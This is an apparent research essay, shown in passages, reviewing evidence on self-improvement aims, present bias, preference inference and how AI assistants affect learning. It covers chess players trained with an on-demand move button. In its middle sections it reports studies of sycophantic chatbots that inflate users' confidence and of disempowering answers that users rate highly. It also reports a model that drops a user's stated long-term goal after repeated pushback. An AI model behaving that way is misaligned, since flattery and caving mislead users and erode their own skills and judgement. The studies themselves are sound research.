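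People do have some moral ambitions. Sun, Wilt and colleagues (2023) asked 1,818 people, across two studies, to describe one change that would make them more moral. According to PsyPost's *New study provides insights on people's motivations to be moral* (2023), participants were more motivated to make changes they thought would benefit themselves and, to a lesser extent, changes that would benefit others. PsyPost also reports the researchers' caveat that they asked about improvements people felt motivated to make, not ones they were already attempting.

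Self-interest shapes the other goals too. *Personality change through a digital-coaching intervention* cites a study that let people choose only three goals. They preferred to become more sociable, more productive, and less anxious or depressed rather than more assertive or responsible. The paper suggests that people choose the traits most closely tied to how their lives go. Hudson and colleagues similarly note that students want to be more conscientious when they are unhappy with college, perhaps because they expect it to help.

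Some people who say they want to improve themselves may want only a result, such as a course certificate or less anxiety. An AI that satisfies this desire will support their growth only as long as growth is the best way to get the result. It could instead make an anxious person calmer by taking over whatever worries her. The defence therefore depends on many people wanting to become a certain kind of person, but surveys of self-change seldom separate them from people who want the results.

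### Whether people change in the direction they want

Some evidence suggests that these wishes have effects. *Volitional personality trait change* (Hudson and Fraley, 2015) reports two 16-week experiments in which people who started with a goal to increase a trait tended to rate themselves higher on it over time and to report more of the daily behaviour that goes with it. Robinson and colleagues found no such link when they measured people twice, a year apart. In 2020, Hudson and three co-authors pooled a dozen intensive studies and concluded that change goals robustly predict growth in the trait. That supports the shorter-term result but leaves open whether the changes last.

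Hudson and Fraley also tried to help people change by randomly assigning some participants to write three goals a week that fitted the trait they wanted, such as inviting two friends to lunch on Tuesday. These participants changed more than the control group in extraversion, conscientiousness and emotional stability in one experiment, but not in the other. Many of the goals were as vague as "be more social", which made it hard to tell whether anyone had met them.

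Hudson, Briley and colleagues designed their 2018 study to test whether wanting to change a trait is enough to change it. They recruited 377 students from personality psychology courses at two American universities and followed them for a 15-week semester. At the start, the students chose which traits to work on. Each week they rated themselves on a 60-item questionnaire, accepted some challenges from a prepared list, and reported how often they had carried out the previous week's. The list had 50 concrete challenges for each trait, some of which built up in steps. A student who wanted to be more extraverted might begin by listing questions to ask people, then say hello to someone new, and later introduce herself and ask that person two questions.

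Accepting challenges did not predict any change in the trait, but completing them did. The difference is not surprising, since accepting a challenge takes only a click and completing one takes some courage. The result is still a concern in the case of the programming student, because telling an assistant that she wants to program is like accepting a challenge.

The study has weaknesses. The students rated themselves, and someone who has just introduced herself to three strangers may call herself outgoing whether or not she has changed much. Hudson and colleagues did not assign students to complete challenges, so those who did might have changed anyway. Only 115 students took part in the fifteenth round, and students who began less conscientious, and so had the most to gain from the programme, tended to complete fewer rounds.

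### How much intentions change behaviour

An intention is stronger than a wish, because someone who intends to do something has decided to do it. Health psychologists have measured how well intentions predict behaviour. McDermott (2016) reports an average correlation of 0.53 between the two, so intentions account for 28% of the variation in behaviour. But people who already run every morning also intend to run tomorrow, so the correlation may overstate how much intentions affect behaviour.

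Webb and Sheeran (2006) reviewed 47 experiments in which researchers randomly assigned people to a treatment that strengthened their intentions, then compared their behaviour with that of a control group. On average, the treatments raised intentions by 0.66 standard deviations (d) and behaviour by 0.36. If both are roughly normally distributed, the average treated person had stronger intentions than about 75% of the control group, but did more of the intended behaviour than only about 64%.

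Prestwich and colleagues (2015), in *Implementation intentions*, conclude that intentions influence behaviour, but give people less control over it than the correlations had suggested. Sheeran and Webb reach the same conclusion in their later review, *The Intention-Behavior Gap*, and add that statistical simulations support it. Rhodes and Dickau (2012) repeated the analysis for physical activity alone and found that changes in intention had a weaker effect on behaviour, which McDermott contrasts with the earlier result.

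The experiments tried to change people's intentions by informing or persuading them. A student who chose programming for herself may have a firmer intention than someone who has just read a leaflet about exercise. Averages also don't show which people fail to follow through. Prestwich and colleagues describe a breakdown that sorts people into four groups by whether they intended to act and whether they did. Only the group who intended to act and did not is a problem for the defence, because an assistant that follows their behaviour will not give them what they decided on.

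### Paying for visits that never happen

People can state an intention in a survey without spending any money on it. In *Paying Not to Go to the Gym*, DellaVigna and Malmendier (2006) studied people who had paid to act on theirs, using three years of records on 7,752 members of three health clubs in New England. At two of the clubs, a member could buy a ten-visit pass at $10 a visit or take a monthly contract at $70 to $85 that renewed automatically until she cancelled. An annual contract cost as much as ten monthly payments.

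The 866 members who began with a monthly contract and paid the full price or close to it made an average of 4.4 visits a month over the first six months. They paid about $17 a visit, and 80% of them would have saved money with passes. Over a whole membership, the average loss was about $600 out of about $1,400 spent.

Gym members seem to have expected to go more often than they did. DellaVigna and Malmendier asked 48 gym users in a Californian shopping mall how many visits they expected to make in the next month, and the average answer was 9.5. Attendance at the three clubs averaged 4.2 visits a month. The comparison is rough because the people in the mall were not members of those clubs. When asked to suppose that they would go only five times a month, 30 of the 48 preferred the passes to the monthly contract, which suggests that optimism about attendance made the contract attractive.

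Members were also slow to leave. On average, 2.3 full months passed between a monthly member's last visit and the end of the contract, at a cost of $187. For a fifth of them, the gap was at least four months. After a year, people on monthly contracts were 17% more likely to still be enrolled than people who had signed up for a year, even though the monthly members had paid extra for the freedom to cancel.

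### Present bias

The standard explanation for plans like these is present bias, which means giving extra weight to costs and benefits that fall now. Economists write it with two discount factors, beta (β) and delta (δ). If u₀ is what a person gets today, u₁ what she gets tomorrow, and so on, she values a course of action today at

U = u₀ + β(δu₁ + δ²u₂ + δ³u₃ + …)

Delta reduces the weight of each further day by the same proportion, which by itself never makes her change her mind. Beta is below 1 and reduces the weight of every day except today. When tomorrow becomes today, its costs and benefits are no longer multiplied by beta, so her ranking can reverse.

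Suppose an evening of study takes 6 units of effort from the programming student and brings her 8 units of benefit later, with β = 0.7 and δ = 1. The day before, both the effort and the benefit lie in the future, so studying is worth 0.7 × (8 − 6) = 1.4 to her and she plans to do it. When the evening comes, the effort counts in full but the benefit is still discounted, so studying is worth 0.7 × 8 − 6 = −0.4 and she drops the plan.

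Now give her an AI system whose finished answer is worth 1 to her at once.

| Option | Value the day before | Value on the day |
|---|---|---|
| Study | 0.7 × (8 − 6) = 1.4 | 0.7 × 8 − 6 = −0.4 |
| Take the AI answer | 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 | 1 |
| Do neither | 0 | 0 |

The day before, she still prefers to study. On the day, the margin against studying has grown from 0.4 to 1.4. She would not have studied at either margin, but a friend trying to persuade her now has to offer something worth more than three times as much.

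The assistant does change what other students do. On the day, studying is worth 8β − 6, which is positive if β is above 0.75 but exceeds the value of the AI answer only if β is above 0.875. A student with a β of 0.8 would have studied as planned before the assistant existed, but now she takes the answer. The assistant therefore does the most damage to people with a mild bias who used to keep to their plans. Learners who can call for help at any time are in roughly this position, as are the chess players in an experiment described later.

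People seldom face an all-or-nothing choice. Laibson (2018) gives a version in which effort e lowers utility by ½e² now and raises it by e later. When the person plans in advance, the best effort is 1, but when the time comes she chooses an effort equal to β. With β = 0.7, she does 70% of the work she planned.

Laibson also distinguishes people by whether they foresee their own impatience. A sophisticate knows that her future selves will be as impatient as she is now, so she does not expect to quit smoking next week, though she wishes she would. A naif expects to quit next week, although she has failed before. A sophisticate therefore has a reason to ask an assistant to restrict her later choices, an arrangement known as a commitment device, while a naif sees no need for one.

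The gym members look more like naifs. A sophisticate might buy a monthly membership to make herself go, but she would not keep paying after she stopped going. DellaVigna and Malmendier calculate that a sophisticate with a beta of 0.8 who no longer attended would cancel within about five days on average. A naif keeps meaning to cancel tomorrow. They calculate that a naif with a beta of 0.7 who rarely attends would take about as long to cancel as the members did, which was more than 60 days. Other economists' estimates of beta from field data lie between 0.5 and 0.8.

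Present bias is one explanation, but DellaVigna and Malmendier say that the members might instead have overestimated how efficient they would be at getting to the gym and at cancelling, which would produce the same pattern without any problem of self-control. Pressure from sales staff could also explain some of it. But members of one health insurance plan had received a written list of their options, including a $6 visit, and those who chose a monthly contract still paid $10.31 a visit.

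### Serious films for next week

People's choice of gym contract reflects both what they want and what they expect. *Mixing virtue and vice* (Read, Loewenstein and Kalyanaraman, 1999) studied a simpler choice, between light films like *Four Weddings and a Funeral* and serious ones like *Schindler's List*. When choosing a film for the same night, 66% of people took a light one, compared with 37% when choosing for the following Wednesday and 29% for the Wednesday after that.

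In two experiments with real choices, people made more far-sighted choices when they chose everything in advance than when they chose one item at a time. In the first they chose films, and in the second they chose between instant-win lottery tickets and tickets for a later prize draw. Present bias predicts the result for films if a serious film takes some effort to watch and benefits the viewer afterwards.

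Some of that difference may arise because people like variety when they choose several things together, as Read and colleagues had also predicted. Someone who would pick a light film every night if she chose one night at a time may include a serious one in a set of three just to avoid having three of a kind.

Katherine Milkman (2009) and her co-authors looked for the same pattern outside the laboratory, in four months of records from Quickflix, an Australian company that rented DVDs by post. Customers kept documentaries and other worthy films longer than light ones. When they rented a worthier film before a lighter one, they were also more likely to return the two in reverse order. The effect was small. In her dissertation, *Studies of Intrapersonal Conflict and its Implications* (2009), Milkman reports a 1.3% increase in the chance of such a reversal, from a baseline of 12%.

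The gap in how long customers kept the films also narrowed as they used the service more. The published version, *Highbrow Films Gather Dust*, suggests that people may learn about their own present bias and get better at curbing it. They may also have stopped ordering documentaries they were never going to watch, which would mean they adjusted their aspirations without changing their behaviour.

### The case for trusting what people do

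A critic can read nearly all of this evidence as counting against the defence. On this reading, many aspirations are statements that are easy to make and commit the speaker to nothing. Others are ideals that people have borrowed from parents, teachers or advertisements. If the student has said for three years that she wants to program but has never practised, the way she spends her evenings may show what she wants after thinking it over. An assistant that steers her towards practice would then be serving a wish she does not have.

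The surveys cannot rule this out, because nearly everyone says yes when asked whether they would like more of a trait that everyone admires. The gym data also give it some support. Only about 40% of members who had signed up for a year were still on a monthly or annual contract in the fifteenth month. Some of the rest had surely moved away or switched to passes, but others had tried the gym for a year and decided against it.

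A longer view does not always favour effort, either. *Repenting Hyperopia* argues that people come to regret having chosen work over pleasure, and that this regret grows with time, as guilt about indulging fades and a sense of having missed out remains. The paper reports the same pattern when people imagined judging today's choice from far in the future. In ten years, a student may wish she had gone to more parties in her first term. If so, an assistant that always assumes she would choose the harder option on reflection will sometimes be wrong about her.

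The two readings predict different behaviour when people must give something up to act on what they say. Empty talk should stop, even if the sacrifice is a week away. A sincere but present-biased person will agree to the sacrifice in advance and back out when the time comes. By this test, the gym members and the film-choosers were mostly sincere. The members paid hundreds of dollars for a plan they did not carry out, and the film-choosers picked the serious film when they were really going to receive it. The students' acceptance of Hudson's challenges is weak evidence of sincerity, because they gave up nothing by accepting.

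Borrowed ideals are harder to detect, because people pay to pursue those too. Someone might buy a gym membership to feel virtuous. DellaVigna and Malmendier doubt that this explains their results, since an annual contract should make a person feel even more virtuous, yet fewer annual members stayed on. But a man who joined because his colleagues all run marathons could overestimate his attendance just as a sincere enthusiast would. Their data show that people misjudge what they will do, but not whether the ideal they were pursuing was their own.

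A reading between these two is that the student sincerely planned to study but underestimated the burden. Suppose the burden turns out to be 9 rather than 6. Studying is then worth 8 − 9 = −1 to her even without present bias, and she is right to stop. From outside, this looks the same as a failure of self-control, since in both cases she plans to study and then does not.

People's behaviour after someone has helped them follow through is better evidence of what they want. If the student practises for a month because of an outside push and stops when it ends, the critic has a point. If she carries on, how she spent her earlier evenings was a poor guide to what she wanted.

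### When the longer aim wins

In *Incentives to Exercise*, Charness and Gneezy (2009) tested this by paying people to go to a gym a number of times in one month, then ending the payments. In two studies, attendance afterwards rose markedly compared with the control groups. The whole rise came from people who had not been regular gym-goers before, and whose behaviour, on the critic's reading, had shown that they did not want to exercise.

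The critic can reply that the payment gave participants a new taste for exercise. That may be true of some of them, though the attendance figures don't show whether it is. Either way, a month of exercising was enough to make a good number of people exercise more when nobody was paying them. Acland and Levy (2011) also found increases among undergraduates that lasted a few months, but John and colleagues (2011) found no lasting effect from an incentive programme in another setting.

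Some people go to the gym regularly without being paid to. A fifth of the monthly members in New England went often enough that each visit cost them less than $10. Annual members who stayed for a second year averaged about six visits a month, compared with 4.4 for all annual members in their first year. These people had plans that suited them, and most of the others had dropped out. They were a minority, which is a problem for a defence meant to cover people in general.

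In the digital-coaching study, people who had signed up to change their personality changed most in anxiety, sociability, productivity and organisation. The study suggests that they may have worked harder on the aspects they cared about most. If so, the strength of a desire makes some difference once a person is regularly prompted to act on it. By signing up, though, the participants had already done more than the student who only says she wants to program.

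In most of these cases, someone else provided a structure, whether a payment, a weekly list or a coach, and the person then did the work repeatedly. An AI system could provide the prompts cheaply, and a user who wanted them would be getting what she asked for. But the same system can also do the work for her. Hudson's students changed when they completed the challenges themselves, and an assistant that writes the student's code does that work in the student's place.

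## How an AI system tells a lasting aim from a passing want

An assistant has to infer what the student wants in order to decide whether to write her code or leave the work to her. It can observe her choices, collect her ratings of its answers, or ask her. The self-improvement defence works only if some combination of these lets the assistant distinguish a lasting aim from a momentary want.

### The desire that won

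A person's choice shows which desire she acted on, but not which one she wanted to act on. Frankfurt's willing and unwilling addicts both take the drug, so an observer who saw only that could not tell which one would welcome a cure.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a general version of this point. They treat behaviour as the product of two unknowns: a person's preferences, and the more or less rational way in which she turns preferences into actions. An observer sees only the product, and different pairs can give the same one:

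She wants the code and acts on what she wants → she takes the code

She wants to learn and gives in to temptation → she takes the code

Any set of preferences can explain any behaviour if it is paired with the right pattern of irrationality, and the pair need not be sensible. For example, the student might want above all to avoid finished code, but always do the opposite of what she wants.

Occam's razor, the common scientific rule of choosing the simplest of several explanations that fit the data equally well, does not help here because some absurd explanations are among the simplest. For example, the student might be perfectly rational and want to do exactly what she does, or perfectly irrational and want the opposite. Either explanation is barely longer than a bare description of her behaviour, while a true account of her aims and weaknesses would probably be longer.

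The observer therefore has to add an assumption about how people's choices depart from their preferences. In Bayes' rule, that assumption is part of P(behaviour | preferences), the probability that someone with given preferences would behave in a given way. Suppose the assistant starts out thinking it equally likely that the student prefers the code on the whole and that she prefers to learn, and then sees her take the code on nine nights out of ten. If it assumes that people pick what they prefer 90% of the time, the odds that she prefers the code become about 43 million to one (9⁸). If it assumes that even a student who prefers to learn would take the code on 90% of nights, because the temptation is so strong at that hour, the odds stay at one to one no matter how many more nights it observes.

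It may still be possible to infer people's aims from their choices. People often make correct assumptions about each other's weaknesses. Present bias is one such assumption, and the gym and film studies give some reason to think many people have it. But an assumption can also determine the conclusion in advance. A designer who assumes that finished code strongly tempts everybody will infer a hidden wish to learn in every user who takes it, including those who have none.

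### Why longer use can mean a happier or an unhappier user

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) model what happens when a company takes its users' choices at face value. The company runs a feed of posts or videos and wants only to make its users happy, but it can see only how long they stay. The researchers compare this company to a party host who sees that a guest has emptied a bowl of crisps and refills it, while the guest is hoping that someone will take the bowl away.

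In the model, each user consists of two decision-makers. System 1 is impulsive and reacts only to the item the user has just seen. System 2 looks ahead, and the model treats its preferences as the user's real ones. Each item appeals to system 1 with probability p, which Kleinberg and his co-authors call the content's moreishness. When it does, the user goes straight on to the next item without considering whether to leave. Otherwise system 2 decides whether to continue. System 2 gets an average value of v̄ from each item while it is interested, and after each item its interest continues with probability q, which they call the content's span. Once it loses interest, further items are worth nothing to it. With every item, the user also gives up W, the value of whatever they could have been doing instead.

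A visit therefore has two phases. While system 2 is interested, the user sees 1/(1 − q) items on average and gains v̄ − W from each. After that, she stays until an item fails to appeal to system 1. This second phase lasts p/(1 − p) items on average, and she loses W on each. Adding the phases gives her expected welfare S and the expected length of her visit T:

S = (v̄ − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

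System 2 foresees this and stays away if S would be negative. The table shows the results for five feeds when W = 1 and v̄ = 3.

| Feed | p | q | Items per visit | Welfare per visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original feed | 0 | 0.5 | 2 | 4 |
| Holds her interest longer | 0 | 0.8 | 5 | 10 |
| More moreish | 0.75 | 0.5 | 5 | 1 |
| More moreish still | 0.8 | 0.5 | 6 | 0 |
| Slightly more again | 0.85 | 0.5 | 0 (she stays away) | 0 |

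If a company changed its feed and visits grew from two items to five, it would not know whether it had more than doubled its users' welfare or cut it by three-quarters. If it took the growth as a good sign and kept changing the feed to make people want more, use would keep rising until people suddenly quit, with no warning in the length of their visits.

Moreishness can also come with something that system 2 values. Suppose v̄ rises with p as v̄ = 3 + 2p, while q stays at 0.5. As p goes from 0 to 0.5, the average visit grows from two items to three and welfare rises from 4 to 5. Welfare then falls, reaching zero when p is about 0.88 and the user is seeing more than nine items a visit. In this case, longer visits indicate higher welfare only up to an average of three items.

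Kleinberg and his co-authors had feeds in mind, but use is even harder to interpret with a programming assistant. Handing over finished code takes a minute, while helping the student find her own bug may take an hour. A short session could mean the assistant did her work for her or that she needed only a small hint, so the company could not correct its mistake simply by aiming for shorter sessions.

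The model also assumes that the preferences of the forward-looking self, system 2, are the ones that count, which the defence has to prove. Even if they are, those preferences may be for an easy life. The model shows how a company can misread users whose own preferences conflict, but it does not show that users' system 2 preferences usually include a wish to learn.

Other evidence can help the company. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest asking people after a visit how satisfied they are, and checking whether longer visits leave them more satisfied. In their model, if p is greater than q, there is always some length beyond which longer visits mean lower welfare. The company could also count how many people visit, since longer visits by fewer people suggest moreish content. Or it could insert a break into the feed and see who leaves, because a break gives system 2 a chance to decide. Kleinberg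 and colleagues add that a designer can draw conclusions from such experiments only by assuming something about how a break or a new feature affects people, which is the kind of assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann showed to be unavoidable.

### What a rating measures

A rating looks like better evidence than a choice, because the person has at least stopped to judge. To train an assistant on raters' comparisons, developers commonly fit a score r to every answer so that the difference between two scores predicts the raters' choice:

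P(raters prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Suppose a student asks for help with some code, and 70% of raters prefer finished code to a hint. The finished code then scores about 0.85 higher than the hint, since ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85. The student's exam in June affects the score only if raters think of it. The score also doesn't distinguish the 30% who wanted the hint from everyone else unless something in the request sets them apart.

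In the perspective paper *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026), most of them researchers at Google, call this narrow focus on immediate preferences "alignment myopia". Like Anderson and colleagues, they object that ratings miss delayed effects, such as a gradual loss of skill. Some developers have reduced their reliance on ratings by training models on written principles, but Denton and her colleagues point out these methods still mostly judge one answer at a time.

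Measuring what happens to people later is the obvious remedy, but long studies are slow and expensive, and it is hard to trace an outcome months afterwards to particular answers because so much else has happened in the person's life. Denton and her co-authors also draw a warning from the companies that recommend videos and posts. When these companies saw that clicks were a poor guide to what people valued, many turned to longer-term measures, usually whether users kept coming back. But a person can keep coming back to something that does her little good, as the moreish feeds in the table show.

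Records of real conversations suggest that the problem with ratings occurs in practice. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined conversations with the assistant Claude for signs that it might be disempowering its users, for instance by taking over their judgements. Users gave a thumbs-up to conversations with moderate or severe signs more often than to the average conversation. The study also found that a model trained to prefer helpful, honest and harmless answers sometimes preferred the more disempowering answer.

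It leaves open two explanations for these ratings. Short-term approval may be a poor measure of what people want, or people may have a robust desire to defer. If the second is right, the ratings are accurate, and a preference-satisfying AI would have every reason to take over. A thumbs-up doesn't show which is right, because someone who welcomes dependence and someone who will later regret it can both be pleased with the same answer.

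### Feeling that one has learned

Perhaps, at the end of the course, the student could rate how much she had learned instead of how much she liked each answer. That would remove the pressure of the deadline, but it would work only if people can tell how much they have learned.

Deslauriers and colleagues (2019) compared university physics students who listened to lectures with others who worked through problems in class. The students who worked through problems scored higher on a test but felt they had learned less, probably because struggling with a problem feels like failing to understand it, while a fluent lecture makes the subject seem clear. Finished code with a tidy explanation could easily have the same effect as the lecture.

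Other research gives mixed support to the result about feelings. In a survey reported in *Instructor facilitation mediates students' negative perceptions of active learning instruction*, 77% of students in lecture-based classes felt that they had learned a great deal, compared with 67.5% in classes with a lot of group activity. Students in the active classes were also slightly less likely to consider the material useful or important. This is only an association, and the students' answers cannot show which classes taught them more. In a randomised trial reported in *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School*, however, medical students thought they had learned more in the interactive sessions. The paper suggests that students who have a degree and a year of medical school may be better judges of their own learning. If so, feedback from a student in her first term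 of programming is among the least reliable an assistant could get.

An assistant can make these judgements worse by being sycophantic, that is, by agreeing too readily. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), people used a chatbot to help them discover the rule behind sequences of numbers. Suppose someone guesses "even numbers" when the rule is really "any increasing numbers", and the chatbot gives her 8, 10, 12 as an example. She takes this as confirmation, although the chatbot would have fitted its example to her guess whatever the rule was. A chatbot with no special instructions made people less likely to find the rule and more confident in their wrong answers, much as one told to confirm their guesses did. People who saw random sequences that fitted the true rule did better, because some of those sequences contradicted their guesses.

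In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people who discussed a personal conflict with a sycophantic AI also became more convinced that they had been in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. Neither experiment measured how people judged their own abilities, but Cheng, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Oracles*, cite earlier research in which sycophantic AI inflated those judgements. A student who overrated her abilities in this way would sincerely tell her assistant that its way of helping was working.

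### People who ask AI to decide more often than they think

*LLMs as Oracles* is about personal questions, such as whether to take a job or how to answer a friend, so it covers judgement more than skill. It is still unusually useful for working out how to tell lasting aims from passing wants, because it compares what people asked AI to do over several years with what they believed they had asked, and then with what they thought of the record of their requests.

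Cheng and colleagues sorted requests by whether the person handed the judgement over to the AI, which they call "oracle use". Asking what one's fitness goals should be counts as oracle use, but asking for ways to work them out does not, because the person wants help deciding for herself. Oracle use also includes asking what another person's message means, asking whether one was in the wrong, and having the AI decide what to say in a message and write it. An AI model did the sorting, and it agreed with two human experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other.

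In about 60,000 personal prompts sent to ChatGPT between February 2023 and May 2024, the share of requests for an interpretation or a verdict (oracle use) grew, while the share of requests for options shrank. A smaller collection of 8,526 prompts from 2026 showed more oracle use among people under 34 and among those who used AI at least weekly. Cheng and her co-authors then asked 52 Americans to donate their ChatGPT or Claude histories, which came to 140,834 messages from December 2022 to August 2026. Oracle use rose steadily as a share of the donors' personal questions, though the early part of this trend is based on very little data, with only 82 messages from three people in the first three months. As a share of all messages, oracle use rose from 7.3% to 13.0%, which was not statistically significant.

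Before seeing any results, the donors ranked the ways in which they used AI. Only 12 of the 52 correctly named their most frequent use. As a group, they ranked asking the AI to decide fourth, but the records showed it was their most frequent use. They ranked asking it to lay out the considerations second, but it was second to last in the records. When a form of oracle use was among a donor's three most common uses, the donor had ranked it near the bottom or left it out 48% of the time, compared with 17% for the more independent uses.

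Almost all the donors accepted the analysis, and 35 expressed surprise. One "felt a little gross" on seeing how often they had asked what to do. Another said they let AI decide when they were under stress but preferred to work things out for themselves when life was calmer. This closely matches the student's conflict. Twenty-three donors said they used AI more than they would like, 25 about the right amount, and 4 less than they would like. When asked to name one change they would make, 19 said they would hand over fewer judgements, 7 wanted to use AI more, and 6 wanted no change.

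An assistant that learned only from requests would have learned the wrong thing about the dissatisfied donors, who were a little under half of the group. But one that assumed everyone secretly wanted more independence would have been wrong about many of the others. The way the researchers presented the results may also have contributed to the dissatisfaction. They took care not to suggest any harms, but they described oracle use as "Tell me what to think or do" and the alternative as "Help me work it out myself", and few people would be proud to see their use described the first way. The researchers did not check whether anyone later changed, so the donors' resolutions are no better evidence than the challenges that Hudson's students accepted.

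The donors were also a select group. Of the 932 people who began the survey, 139 qualified because they regularly used AI for personal questions, and 52 of those completed the study.

An assistant also influences the requests it learns from. Cheng and her co-authors reanalysed a three-week experiment that randomly assigned 1,015 people to a chatbot that affirmed them, one that contradicted them, or a balanced one. Oracle use made up 5.4% of messages to the affirming chatbot, 5.5% to the contradicting one and 4.4% to the balanced one. It also rose over the three weeks with the affirming chatbot. The differences are small, but they mean that a developer cannot treat recorded requests as independent evidence of what people wanted before they used the assistant.

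### Choosing as someone who wants to reason

Cheng and her co-authors next tested whether people prefer less directive answers when they have a reason to. They retrained four small models to leave more of the judgement to the user, then showed 198 people ten prompts each, with one answer from an original model and one from its retrained version. Half the participants chose the answer they preferred. The researchers asked the rest to choose as if they wanted to reason about the situation and form their own interpretation.

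| What participants were asked to do | Chose the less directive answer | Chose the original answer |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the answer they preferred | 46% | 54% |
| Choose as someone who wanted to reason for themselves | 53% | 47% |

The preference reversed, as the self-improvement defence would predict, but moved by only seven percentage points. Even people explicitly instructed to favour independent reasoning chose the more directive answer nearly half the time. The 53% is barely distinguishable from an even split (p = 0.048), and that calculation seems to treat the choices as independent, although each person made ten.

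The study may understate the difference for two reasons. The models that had become least directive scored lower on an automatic measure of quality, so some participants may have rejected their answers for being worse in other ways. People who were only pretending to want to reason for themselves may also have chosen less carefully than people who really wanted to. On the other hand, participants gave up nothing by choosing the less directive answer, and fewer of them might have chosen it if they had a real decision to make by morning. A company that collected ratings would see the 46% and conclude that its users slightly preferred to be told what to do.

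An assistant could instead try to infer a user's aims before it answers. Cheng and her co-authors instructed models to list the three most plausible long-term goals behind each request, with a probability for each, and then respond. This did not significantly reduce directive answers. Such answers fell consistently when the researchers told the models that the user wanted to work the matter out for herself, but only slightly when they told them that she wanted to build lasting understanding and skill. However, a direct answer with a good explanation may still teach something.

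The researchers also let the models choose which of three goals a user had: working it out for herself, learning, or getting a fast answer. The three commercial models, GPT-5.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, chose the fast answer for 49–58% of prompts, compared with 0–8% for the four smaller open models. Nobody knows how often the models were right, because the researchers had no record of what the prompt writers wanted. But the results suggest that current assistants can act on a long-term aim fairly well when someone states it, and have more trouble identifying it themselves.

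### When the user keeps pushing

Even an assistant that knows the user's aim may abandon it under pressure. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (Kelley and Riedl, 2026) examines this with GoalPref-Bench, a test the researchers built from 250 scenarios in which a person's long-term goal conflicts with an immediate preference. In one, the person wants to avoid injury but would rather do extreme workouts than build up gradually.

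One copy of an AI model, Qwen3 235B, defended the goal, while another copy played the user and argued with it for ten rounds. The defender could hold its position or reconsider. After each round, a separate model judged whether the defender still favoured the goal. The odds that it had switched to the immediate preference rose by about 42% with each round (a log-odds coefficient of 0.35). If the chance of switching was 5% in the first round, it would be about 55% by the tenth.

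Giving the defender a profile of the user's age, job and personality made no difference. But when the simulated user used that profile to argue from personal experience, the defender's odds of giving way were about four and a half times as high. The student would probably argue this way too, by explaining how little she had slept and how much the mark mattered to her scholarship.

Kelley and Riedl regard this drift as a failure, but Bayes' rule partly supports the defender, since a user who insists ten times probably wants the thing more than one who asks once. The mistake is to treat the strength of her want tonight as evidence that her long-term aim has changed. If she said in September that she wanted to program, the assistant can learn a good deal about her evening from her tenth complaint about the deadline, but very little about that aim.

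The test used simulated users and a single model from 2025, so real people and newer systems may behave differently. Personal details do not always weaken an assistant's judgement. Kelley and Riedl gave nine models a single request for personal advice, and most challenged the user's view of the problem more often when they also had a profile of the user.

### Asking the user

The simplest way to find out what the student wants is to ask her. Her answer to "Is this for a course?" would usually distinguish her from the working programmer who types the same request. Data about late-night requests for code could not do this reliably, however much of it there was. Asking also lets her correct the assistant. And since models behave differently when someone states the user's goal, her answer could change how the assistant responds.

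The wording of the question matters, because nearly everyone claims to want more of an admirable trait, and users are likely to do the same when asked if they want to learn. Suppose that 95% of users who want to learn would say yes, but so would 80% of those who just want the code. If the assistant thought the two equally likely beforehand, a yes would raise the probability that a user wants to learn only to 54%. The assistant could instead ask whether she would take a hint tonight even if she might lose some marks. If 60% of those who want to learn would agree, and 10% of the others, a yes would raise the probability to 86%. The assistant would also learn how much she is willing to give up, which it can't learn from a general statement that she wants to learn.

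If an AI assistant asks a student which of her wants is a lasting aim, her answer will depend on when it asks. At eleven at night, a passing want can influence her answer as easily as her actions. At the start of term, she can answer calmly, but she has to predict situations she hasn't yet faced. If the assistant asks at both times, it will often get two different answers, and it will still need a reason to follow one of them.

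Many people would also give an answer that leaves the assistant to work out most of what they want. When Cheng and her co-authors asked their donors how they would like AI to respond to personal questions, 24 of the 52 wanted an equal balance between being told what to do and being helped to reach their own conclusion. Another 22 leaned towards help with their own conclusion, and 6 towards being told. Someone who asks for a balance has not said which questions she wants to think through herself.

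Asking users fails most clearly when they do not know the answer. Most of the donors misjudged how they used AI, and the physics students misjudged which class had taught them more. An assistant can correct a mistake about use by showing people their own records, as the researchers did, and asking again. Finding out what a student has learned to do alone requires testing her without the assistant, because their conversation records show only what they produced together.

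## What happens when learners can ask AI for help at any time

The fourth claim of the self-improvement defence is that acting on a desire to improve produces real growth. Researchers have tested this by letting people practise with AI help and then taking the help away. The most informative of these experiments used chess club members who had trained for at least a year. As a group, these players had already shown that they wanted to get better, although about half were 18 or younger and parents may have influenced some of their decisions to train.

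### A chess tutor with a help button

Stefanos Poulidis, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani report the experiment in *Self-Regulated AI Use Hinders Long-Term Learning* (2025). They gave 216 players 12 weeks of training at home on an online platform, alongside their usual coaching. Glessmer (2026), in *Currently reading Poulidis et al. (2025)*, notes that players received a base payment of $10 and could earn bonuses of up to $150.

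Players trained against a chess engine set to their own level. *AI-Enabled Chess Training*, the researchers' description of the platform, explains that an alert at critical positions told players there was a best move to find, without naming it. After the player moved, the platform either confirmed the choice or showed the move they had missed and explained why it mattered. Everyone got these alerts, but the researchers also gave a randomly chosen group a button that revealed the best move at any time, with the idea behind it and a suggested continuation.

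After 12 weeks, the players without the button had improved by 64% and those with it by 30%, according to INSEAD Knowledge's *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning*, Poulidis's own account. The button helped players during the training games, and the others caught up only gradually. But in tests without AI, the players who had trained with the button did substantially worse. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning?*, which draws on an interview with Hamsa Bastani, adds that the gap remained when the researchers retested the players some weeks later.

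Players used the button to ask for the best move about five times a game in the first week and 11 times a game by the twelfth, or once every three or four moves. They told the researchers they knew this was bad for them. One said, "Using the option won't win me games against humans later on." When the researchers asked what training they would choose in future, 40% of this group said training with no tips at all, which was the most popular answer. Like many of the people who donated their ChatGPT histories, these players were unhappy with how much they relied on AI.

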